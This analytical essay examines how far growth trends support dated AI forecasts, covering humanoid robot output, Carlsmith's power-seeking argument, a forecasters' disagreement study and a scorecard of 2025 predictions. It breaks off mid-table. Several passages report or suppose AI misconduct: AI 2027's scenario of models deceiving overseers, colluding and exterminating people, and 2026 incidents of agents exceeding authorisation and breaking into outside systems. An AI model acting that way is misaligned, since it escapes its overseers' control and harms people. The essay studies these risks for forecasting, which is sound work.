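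Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, some 500 times Waymo's yearly total at its March 2026 pace. Waymo would match that in about five years at the faster of its two growth rates, or 15 years at the slower one. The California figures may understate Waymo's growth, because the company added seven cities elsewhere in the year to March 2026. Mileage is a poor substitute for ride counts, because Waymo's California mileage rose by 18% in the third quarter while rides fell, and its cars had no passenger for 48% of the distance.

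### How little a fourfold increase means

IDC's figures imply that manufacturers shipped only about 3,000 humanoid robots in 2024. With a base that small, a few customers can produce a very high growth rate. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, expects to have about 1,000 robots working in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. That order would have increased the 2024 world market by a third, but it would add only 0.1% to a market of a million robots.

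The same effect appeared in the third quarter of 2026, when shipments rose to 16,000 from an average of 11,000 a quarter in the first half. Based on Counterpoint's market shares, UBTech accounted for about half of the increase after it launched a line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions. AgiBot shipped slightly fewer robots than its average for the first two quarters. A new product can raise one company's shipments from 500 robots a quarter to 3,000, but that is little evidence that the whole industry can grow from 3 million to 18 million.

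AgiBot's shipment target shows why even short-range extrapolation calls for caution. In July the company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint counted about 14,000 humanoids shipped by the end of September. Unless the target also covers other kinds of robot, AgiBot would need to ship more than five times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third to reach even the lower figure.

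Some forecasts have also been too low. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030. Manufacturers shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Gizmochina (2026) reports that Omdia now expects 2.6 million shipments a year by 2035.

Later growth depends more on how customers use the robots. In the first half of 2026, 34% of shipments went to entertainment and 27% to research and the production of training data, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Manufacturing and logistics together took about 18%, or some 4,000 robots, while factories were installing about 300,000 industrial robots every six months. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives another firm's estimate that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses,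 but "commercial" can include robots that greet visitors.

Demand for dancing robots and research machines could run out well before demand for robots that do useful work begins. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, described a similar case in an essay on mistaken AI predictions, Brooks (2017). The memory in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Continued doubling would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once an iPod could hold a person's whole music collection, few customers wanted to pay for more memory.

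### A million robots a month, or more robots than people

In *AI 2027*, factories produce a million new robots a month by late 2028, with superintelligent AI directing the work. Counterpoint's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is about 5,300 humanoids shipped a month. To reach a million by November 2028, about 27 months after the middle of that quarter, shipments would have to double 7.6 times, or once every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. If shipments doubled every six months, as they did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach a million a month in spring 2030. At the slower pace between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, they would reach it in late 2031.

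Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, said in October 2024 that humanoid robots would probably outnumber people by 2040. The United Nations projects a population of about 9.2 billion for that year. For Musk's prediction to come true, production would have to double about every ten months until the end of 2040, even if no robot ever wore out.

| Product | Growth in yearly output | Period | Doubling time |
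|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | 4,200 to 1.5 million | 1900 to 1916 | 23 months |
| American military aircraft | 2,100 to 86,000 | 1939 to 1943 | 9 months |
| Smartphones worldwide | 170 million to 970 million | 2009 to 2013 | 19 months |
| Humanoids, *AI 2027* | 64,000 to 12 million | 2026 to late 2028 | 3.6 months |
| Humanoids, Musk | 64,000 to 5 billion | 2026 to 2040 | 10 months |

Musk's forecast thus requires growth almost as fast as that of American aircraft production in the Second World War, but for 14 years instead of four. The aircraft industry could not sustain that pace, even though the government was paying for nearly everything the factories could make. From 1939 onwards, output multiplied each year by about 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 1.8 and finally 1.1.

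Musk's exponential path would also require building more than half of all the robots in the final year. That is about 5 billion robots, or four times the world's yearly output of smartphones. At $20,000 each, the low end of the price range Musk expects, they would cost about $100 trillion, nearly as much as the world economy now produces in a year. A more plausible path would level off earlier and therefore have to climb faster at first. If output never exceeded a billion robots a year, it would have to double every five months until 2032 and then stay at that level.

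None of these products grew as fast as *AI 2027* projects for robots. Its defenders can fairly reply that people ran all the earlier expansions, whereas the scenario assumes superintelligence by early 2028. Without that assumption, its date for robots has very little support.

Market forecasts for 2030 are far lower. IDC (2026) expects just over 510,000 shipments. Bank of America expects 1.2 million, about as many robots as factories in *AI 2027* make in five weeks in late 2028. Even these forecasts require output to nearly double each year from 2026.

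### Parts and factories

Making a million humanoids a month would take little raw material compared with making cars. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, a year's output would weigh about as much as half a million cars, and the world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If each had a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours, the robots would use at most a few per cent of the world's battery production.

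Joints are a tighter constraint. Each one needs an actuator, a unit that usually combines a motor, a gearbox and sensors. A humanoid has around 30 actuators, excluding those in its fingers, so making 12 million humanoids a year would require about 360 million actuators. The industrial robots made today have about six joints each and use fewer than 4 million actuators a year in total. Makers of car parts could produce some of the difference, but precise gears and screws require specialised machine tools, and manufacturers would first have to build more of those.

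The motors also use rare-earth magnets. If each robot needs 3 kilograms, making 12 million robots a year would take 36,000 tonnes a year, perhaps a seventh of current world production. That seems manageable for Chinese manufacturers, but their American competitors depend heavily on China, which makes about nine-tenths of the world's supply and began requiring export licences for some magnets in April 2025. The 5 billion robots in the last year of Musk's exponential path would need about 60 times current world production.

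The time it takes to build factories limits rapid growth even when every part is available. If sales double every 3.6 months, a company starting a factory that takes a year to build has to plan for ten times its present sales, or about 30 times if construction takes 18 months. Investors would have to pay for this capacity before knowing whether anyone wanted the robots, much as they would for very large computing projects.

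### Skill, safety and price

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable archive of the forces and touch involved in handling objects. Robot companies therefore create their own data, often by having people guide robots through tasks. Over a quarter of humanoid shipments now go to research and data production. These purchases raise the shipment figures, but they are made because robots still lack the skills that would make them useful elsewhere.

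Factories also need very reliable machines. A robot that handles 2,000 parts a day and succeeds 99% of the time fails 20 times a day, and someone has to clear up after each failure. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers were piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi described factory and warehouse deployments in the third quarter as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and expected clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

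Approval and supervision can slow the deployment of robots that already work, as driverless taxis show. Waymo needed the regulator's permission to expand across California, and federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote staff assisted stopped cars about four times per 100 rides. Humanoids are also harder to stop safely. A fixed robot arm can stop when a person comes too close, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall over if it cuts its power. Doubling a humanoid's height without changing its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, and a fall then releases about 16 times as much energy. The small humanoids that sell well for shows and research are therefore a poor guide to the safety of machines big enough for heavy work.

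Price seems a less serious obstacle. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $30,000 for each humanoid it shipped, though the true average price is probably lower because the company has other income. Spread over three years, $30,000 is $10,000 a year before maintenance. That would be a bargain for a robot that worked two shifts at human speed, but expensive for one that worked at half speed and needed constant supervision. Better software could therefore increase demand more than a moderate price cut would.

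### How production could speed up

Car companies already have large buildings, power connections, suppliers and trained staff, so converting their plants would avoid part of the construction delay. Wartime experience suggests the conversion would still take years. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached its goal of one aircraft an hour only in 1944. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent planners could move much faster, but nobody can test that assumption yet.

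Control software offers faster growth because a company can copy an improvement to every robot it has sold. Many humanoids use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. Developers are now adding world models, which predict how a scene will change, to help robots with long tasks and unfamiliar surroundings. AgiBot reports that its first factory workstation took about four months to put into operation, while later copies took one to two weeks. The shorter time applies to repeating a task the company has already mastered, and the next kind of task may take another four months.

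Robots could also help build robots, as Tesla and the start-up Figure AI plan. Suppose one humanoid takes 1,000 hours of labour, including all its parts, and a finished robot works 5,000 hours a year at human speed. Each robot could then build five more in a year, and the robot population would grow explosively as long as there were enough materials and machine tools. But if robots could do only 10% of the labour, the same human workforce could make at most 11% more robots. The feedback becomes powerful only when robots can do nearly all the work, so it cannot explain how they learn to do that work.

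### Brooks's case against the dates

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Brooks calls Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". His main objection, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, is that people rely on a rich sense of touch to use their hands, which companies cannot capture by training robots mainly on videos of human workers. If he is right, more of the same data will not make robots dexterous.

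Brooks also doubts that robots will get cheaper the way computers did, because a chip can store a bit with fewer and fewer electrons, while a robot still has to lift the same box. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Brooks thinks redesign might eventually cut robot prices about fourfold. His objection is weaker than it sounds, because a fourfold cut would bring a $30,000 humanoid down to $7,500, a price at which usefulness would matter far more than cost.

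His third point is that new hardware spreads slowly. A research van drove itself along a German motorway for 20 kilometres in 1987, and thirty years later no company had a driverless service in regular use. But once Waymo's cars worked well enough, its rides grew tenfold in under two years. This history supports expecting long delays between demonstration and product, but not necessarily slow growth afterwards.

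In January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year for 32 years. Many of them give a "no earlier than" year for an event, which is fairly safe because the prediction fails only if the event comes early. He predicted driverless taxi services in ten major US cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo announced in March 2026 that it was operating in ten.

Brooks did worse on a related question. He expected that no service would let passengers freely choose pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo seems to have offered this in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks has objected that people remain closely involved in running such services. His objection has some force because Waymo uses remote staff, but passengers can already use the cars much like ordinary taxis. In his January 2026 review, he concluded that his predictions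 had held up well and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall.

He has been less reliable about software. In 2017 he described deep learning's success as an isolated event, with no law governing how often such advances would come, but AI has since improved rapidly for years. His doubts about robots learning dexterity are therefore less secure than his doubts about how fast companies can build and install them.

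In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) repeats his newer predictions, which run to January 2036. He expects robot hands to remain far inferior to human ones beyond that date, and walking humanoids to stay too dangerous for close contact with people unless engineers develop new kinds of mechanism. Widespread use of dexterous humanoids in homes before 2036 would clearly prove him wrong, but more shipments to theme parks would not.

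Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots by about 2040, the year in Musk's forecast, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. Manufacturers already disagree about which robots count as humanoids. Unitree, which ships mostly two-legged robots, objects to counting AgiBot's wheeled models. The IFR's definition does not require legs, which would make Musk's forecast somewhat easier to fulfil, but manufacturers would still have to build more than 9 billion robots.

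## From growth trends to a dated catastrophe

A shortage of robots would delay AI's effects on construction and farming, but it might not delay a catastrophe. An AI system outside human control could act through computer networks and through people it paid or deceived. Some forecasters therefore expect human extinction within a few years of the dates when growth curves cross their thresholds. But growth curves are direct evidence for only one part of such a forecast, the date when sufficiently capable AI will exist.

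### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises hold. Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and chose 2070 as the deadline so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The last column gives the answers of superforecasters who reviewed the report for the forecasting company Good Judgment in 2023.

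| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building highly capable AI that plans and grasps the uses of power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
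| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

"Highly capable" here means better than the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith's total is the product of his six figures:

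0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Growth trends directly inform only the first premise. Carlsmith based his 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats the arrival of the relevant systems as a precondition, separate from its claims about misaligned goals, power-seeking and human disempowerment.

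Carlsmith's probabilities for premises 2 to 6 multiply to 7.9%. A reader who became certain of the first premise because of growth curves, but kept his other figures, would therefore raise their estimate of the risk by 2070 only from 5% to about 8%. Carlsmith revised his own estimate to more than 10%, which faster progress alone can't explain. He must also have become more worried about one of the other premises, or about routes to catastrophe that the six leave out.

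The first premise matters more when the deadline is close. If the chance of such systems by 2030 is 10% and the other figures stay the same, the risk by that year is 0.8%. If the chance is 60%, the risk is 4.7%. Both results are probably too high, because the events in premises 4 and 5 would also have to happen before 2030.

Fast growth is also a reason to raise the probabilities of premises 3 to 5. Carlsmith points out that if AI systems increasingly automate their own development, people will have less time to learn from early failures and correct them. But a forecaster cannot work out from a growth rate how much to raise those probabilities.

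The superforecasters doubted the last three premises more than AI's progress. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, while their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. (All six multiply to 0.2%, below the 1% they gave for the whole argument. The two can differ because each figure is the group's typical answer to a separate question.) Their reviews changed his view only a little. He was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on questions about events decades away, where their record is less proven.

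Splitting a forecast into steps can also distort it. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the overall estimate. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe rather than whether it will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He thinks this framing may bias estimates downwards.

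The estimated risk of disaster can depend heavily on whether the steps are treated as necessary for disaster or for safety. With five independent steps, each 80% likely, the risk is 33% if disaster requires all five and 67% if safety does.

### Twenty-two forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why careful people disagree so much about this risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the field. They debated online and in paired video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

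The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years. This is stricter than Carlsmith's test, because humans could lose all their power and still survive in large numbers.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap does not show how far apart experts are in general.

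Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The groups agreed on this claim, which is close to Carlsmith's first premise, but their forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170, so better data on growth in chips or spending could hardly close that gap.

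The two groups also agreed that AI could eventually do great harm. The concerned group put the chance of at least one very bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

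### What could change their minds by 2030

The participants looked for events that would change their forecasts and that anyone could check by 2030. This selection shows each group's median risk of catastrophe by 2100, depending on whether the event happens. Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not average to the group's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
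|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI at least a 5% chance of causing extinction | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
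| The computation needed for the best results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 32% | 23% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Answering the first question would bring the groups closest together, but it would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Most of this narrowing comes from the case in which evaluators find no such abilities and the concerned participants become slightly less worried. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic would become ten times as worried, but the median sceptic thought this had only a 1% chance of happening.

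Such small movements have a mathematical explanation. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradiction, expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Each group cared most about whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If leading safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

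Economic growth was a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Average US growth of 4% would not change either median. The participants also considered world growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070, which would prove many optimists about AI's economic effects right. Ten of the 22 thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four expected no change. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to cause such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control their AI systems.

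### Why the sceptics doubted the later steps

The sceptics' most common objection was that many things would have to go wrong in a short time. They multiplied the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while the concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of the steps to survival, much as in the five-step example above. One concerned participant called these habits of thought "default success" and "default failure".

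Sceptics also argued that killing everyone is very hard, since people live in so many places and conditions. That explains only part of the gap, because the medians were still far apart when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years: 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the other group.

Another dispute concerned what AI systems would aim for. One sceptic compared humans' position under AI to that of cockroaches under humans. People kill cockroaches at home, but no society has tried to exterminate them. The concerned replied that an AI need not care about people either way. It might take the land and energy people depend on, or remove people because they could interfere. They pointed out that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Carlsmith calls a related comparison between humans and chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from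 airtight". People can control much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

Sceptics who accepted that AI would soon do most cognitive work still expected delays. They thought some important tasks would still need humans, robots would lag behind software, and companies and governments would respond to early signs of danger. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, compared with 4% for the concerned. The concerned thought AI could act through people and computers without waiting for robots, and would quickly go from human level to far beyond it.

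A disagreement about evidence underlay all of this. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations. The concerned group thought that past cases are a poor guide to something as new as AI, and that waiting for a demonstration could be fatal. Superforecasters have underestimated AI's progress before, but that is a better reason to doubt their dates than to doubt their view of the later steps, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

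### From 2100 to 2030

Neither 20% nor 0.12% is a forecast for 2030. The simplest way to convert them is to assume that the risk is the same every year. The forecasts date from 2023, so 2030 is 7 years into a period of 77. If R is the risk by 2100, then

risk by 2030 = 1 − (1 − R)^(7/77)

This gives about 2% for the concerned group and 0.01% (roughly one in 9,000) for the sceptics. On this assumption, even the concerned group's median implies about a 98% chance of reaching 2030 without such a catastrophe.

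People worried about an AI catastrophe, however, do not think the yearly risk is constant. They think it stays close to zero until AI becomes capable enough to overpower people, and that the outcome becomes clear fairly soon afterwards. If humanity survives, they expect the risk to fall again, because people will probably have learned to control AI.

Their other answers show this pattern. They gave a 35% chance that one of the very bad outcomes would happen before 2100. At a constant yearly rate, the chance that it first happened in the following century would be 28%, but they gave 3%. The sceptics' answers are much closer to a constant rate. They gave 7.6% before 2100, which implies 9% for the following century, and they gave 12%.

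If the whole risk depends on the arrival of powerful AI, a 20% risk by 2100, divided by the 88% chance of such AI by then, gives a 23% chance of catastrophe once it exists. If there is a 10% chance that it arrives early enough for any resulting catastrophe to happen by 2030, the risk by 2030 is 2.3%, close to the constant-rate figure. If that chance is 50%, the risk is about 11%. Growth trends can help a forecaster choose between 10% and 50%, and so estimate how much of the risk falls before 2030, but they don't help estimate the 23% chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists.

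The sceptics could reject the constant rate for the opposite reason. They expect dangerous AI to come late, so they may put the risk before 2030 well below 0.01%.

### How *AI 2027* ends

In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, American and Chinese AI systems make a deal that serves neither country's people and build an economy of factories and robots. In mid-2030, the AI finds the remaining humans an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

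The other ending diverges from this one in late 2027, when a committee overseeing the leading company has evidence that the company's best model is deceiving its makers and must decide whether to keep using it. If the committee votes to continue, everyone dies. If it votes to slow down, the company builds models whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives. The same computing power, algorithms and research feedback therefore lead to either outcome, depending on how the committee votes.

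The fatal ending of AI 2027 came from repeatedly asking what would plausibly happen next. The other ending was added later to show a more hopeful course. AI 2027 did not claim that extinction by 2030 was more likely than not. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, which leaves about a one in five chance of events moving at least as fast. If half of such fast futures ended in extinction, the chance of extinction on the scenario's schedule would be about 10%. The half is invented for illustration, and growth curves provide less evidence about it than about the rest of the calculation.

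### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Several times in 2026, AI agents at leading developers went beyond what people had authorised, and in some cases broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. This behaviour makes it harder to argue that AI systems will only do what their makers intend, and it is closer to the demonstrations the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023.

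The incidents are weaker evidence for the rest of Carlsmith's argument. His fourth premise involves damage on the scale of $1 trillion, and the incidents caused far less. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may also not be trying to gain lasting power, though it may use some of the same methods. Developers paused some of their work in response, which suggests that early failures can lead to corrections, but it does not show that corrections would come in time with a more capable system.

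Incident counts are also weak evidence for dates, because they depend on how much people use agents. If agents ran for ten times as many hours as a year earlier and broke rules half as often per hour, incidents would still rise fivefold, and a forecaster who extended that curve would mistake growth in use for growth in danger.

We should not expect the incidents to bring the two groups' forecasts together either. Suppose the incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who started with a 20% probability of catastrophe should then move to 43%, and one who started at 0.12% should move to 0.36%. To reach 20%, the second forecaster would need evidence about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the other.

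### Precaution without a date

People who worry about catastrophe can accept all of this and reply that precautions can be justified without a predicted date. Homeowners insure against fire without predicting when one will happen. By the same reasoning, a government can require safety tests without accepting *AI 2027*'s timeline, and if it waits until the date is clear, it could act too late.

Several sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project accepted much of this. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance. The expected death tolls are a reason to take even small risks seriously. A 0.01% chance of killing all 8.3 billion people means 830,000 expected deaths, and a 2% chance means 166 million.

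A single probability may also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but someone who wanted to be ready for a star would note that it could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance, and recommends reporting both what the evidence supports and what it leaves possible. A decision-maker could then prepare for a catastrophe before 2030 without calling it likely.

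This is a good argument for measures that are cheap or useful whenever the danger comes, such as safety research, security and independent testing. It is less decisive for measures that require large sacrifices. If governments could sustain a halt to AI development for only two years, they would need to know roughly when to begin. A halt would also delay any benefits of AI, such as new medicines. A halt that halved the risk before 2030 would lower it by one percentage point on the concerned group's constant-rate figure, but by only about 0.005 points on the sceptics'.

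## How earlier dated forecasts turned out

Many forecasts about AI's nearer future have reached their target dates, but nobody can score forecasts of an AI catastrophe yet. Some forecasters extrapolated the growth trends, and others expected them to slow.

### Predictions from 2025 that trusted the trends

Three well-known sets of predictions date from 2025. In March, Dario Amodei predicted how much code AI would soon write. In April, *AI 2027* gave numerical predictions, including the projections of computing power in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). In September, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser extended the trend in METR's time horizons into 2026.

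| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| AI writes essentially all code (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed |
| 85% on a standard coding test (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue runs at $18 billion a year (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | End of 2025 | About $20 billion |
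| World has AI chips worth 18 million H100s (Dean) | April 2025 | End of 2025 | About 20 million |
| Models work alone for a full day (Schrittwieser) | September 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, missed at 80% |
| A model matches experts in many industries (Schrittwieser) | September 2025 | End of 2026 | Met on one test, not on others |

### A full day's work

Schrittwieser, who works at Anthropic, predicted in his blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that models would "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" by mid-2026.

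METR's chart shows the 50% time horizon, and by that measure Schrittwieser's prediction came true months early, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. At 80% success, the prediction missed its deadline, but possibly by only a few weeks. Naam puts the best model's 80% horizon at about four hours in early 2026. If it then doubled every four months, it would have passed eight hours in about July.

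The data he had in September 2025 supported only the weaker reading, that models would complete eight-hour tasks half the time, and not the reading that they would do so dependably. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. The 50% horizon would reach eight hours in March 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in August 2026 if it doubled every seven. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, 4.3 doublings short, so even at the faster pace the 80% horizon would not reach eight hours until January 2027.

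The type of task matters even more than the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years for software tasks whose results are easy to check. OpenAI's published success rates on its own research work suggest a 50% horizon of little more than two hours in October. Cotra has guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's will exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, but she doubts that METR can create enough long tasks to measure it. She also wonders whether the concept still applies to projects that take several weeks.

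Schrittwieser's second prediction, whose deadline is a few weeks away, was that at least one model would match human experts in many industries by the end of 2026. He based it on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from dozens of occupations. The prediction came true on that test almost immediately. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as professionals on about 71% of the tasks.

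Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will do people's jobs, even when hundreds of experts help make them realistic, as with GDPval. Models also did worse on less tidy work. In November, the best system still failed most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and no system met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

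### Ninety per cent of code

Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it within 12. He did not say whose code he meant, but the 90% prediction almost certainly failed for the software industry as a whole. In April 2025, Google's chief executive put AI's share of new code there at over 30%, so even Google's share would have had to nearly triple in five months to reach 90% in time.

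In October 2025, Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a lower figure, with Claude writing over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. On that measure, the forecast was too early even at Anthropic, though still much closer to the truth than a forecast of little change.

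AI's share of Anthropic's code could approach 90% without AI replacing the programmers, mainly because the company was producing far more code. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote a fifth of that code, each engineer was still writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024. If they wrote a tenth, each was writing 0.8 times as much.

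### Two-thirds of the pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has the most detailed score because its authors included many checkable predictions and later graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 100% means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep it from dominating the result. This gave their main estimate of about 65%. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. In a July 2026 update, they raised the main estimate to about 75%.

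The categories differed widely:

- **Coding test.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- **Time horizons.** The 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- **Money.** OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
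- **Research speed-up.** This was well behind. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

The research speed-up scored only 17%, mostly because its starting point was corrected. According to a comment from the AI Futures Project, the trial showed that the forecast's early-2025 estimate of how much AI was helping was too high. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that they had changed their minds more about the level of the speed-up than about its growth.

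By late 2026, the prediction that had scored worst for 2025 looked like it might be roughly right for 2026. The scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of that year, and METR's estimate of the speedup in progress at Anthropic was also 1.9 times. However, the two figures measure different things, and METR's is very uncertain.

Time horizons will be a harder test. In the original model, run at the scenario's speed, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo. The horizon was four hours in March, so that would require almost five doublings in nine months, or one every 55 days, compared with 89 days in METR's fastest estimate.

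In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or between August 2027 and the end of 2028 at 75%. When they also allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the 65% estimate becomes mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The authors graded their own predictions, though they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result. They judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 accurate, including that agents would be impressive but unreliable. They admitted that at least one prediction was easy because it was already true when they made it. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but they estimated its actual lead at no more than two months.

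Marcus wrote in 2025 that reliable agents that truly advanced AI research had only a small chance of arriving by the end of that year. In the grading, agents helped a good deal with coding but much less with other parts of research, which supports his view. He also argued that a late first step would delay every later one, and that the scenario was probably too early by years, if not decades. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace implies a delay of about a year or two, but progress could still slow before the later steps.

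### Dean's forecast of computing power

Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year. He multiplied 1.35-fold annual growth in chips' performance for their size, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, by 1.65-fold annual growth in the chip area manufacturers produce. He thought manufacturers could double their memory and packaging capacity every year, but that chip area would grow more slowly, by a factor of about 1.2, because newer chips are harder to make.

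He then expected the leading company's share of the stock to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its computing power would grow 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4-fold a year.

| Measure | Dean | Measured |
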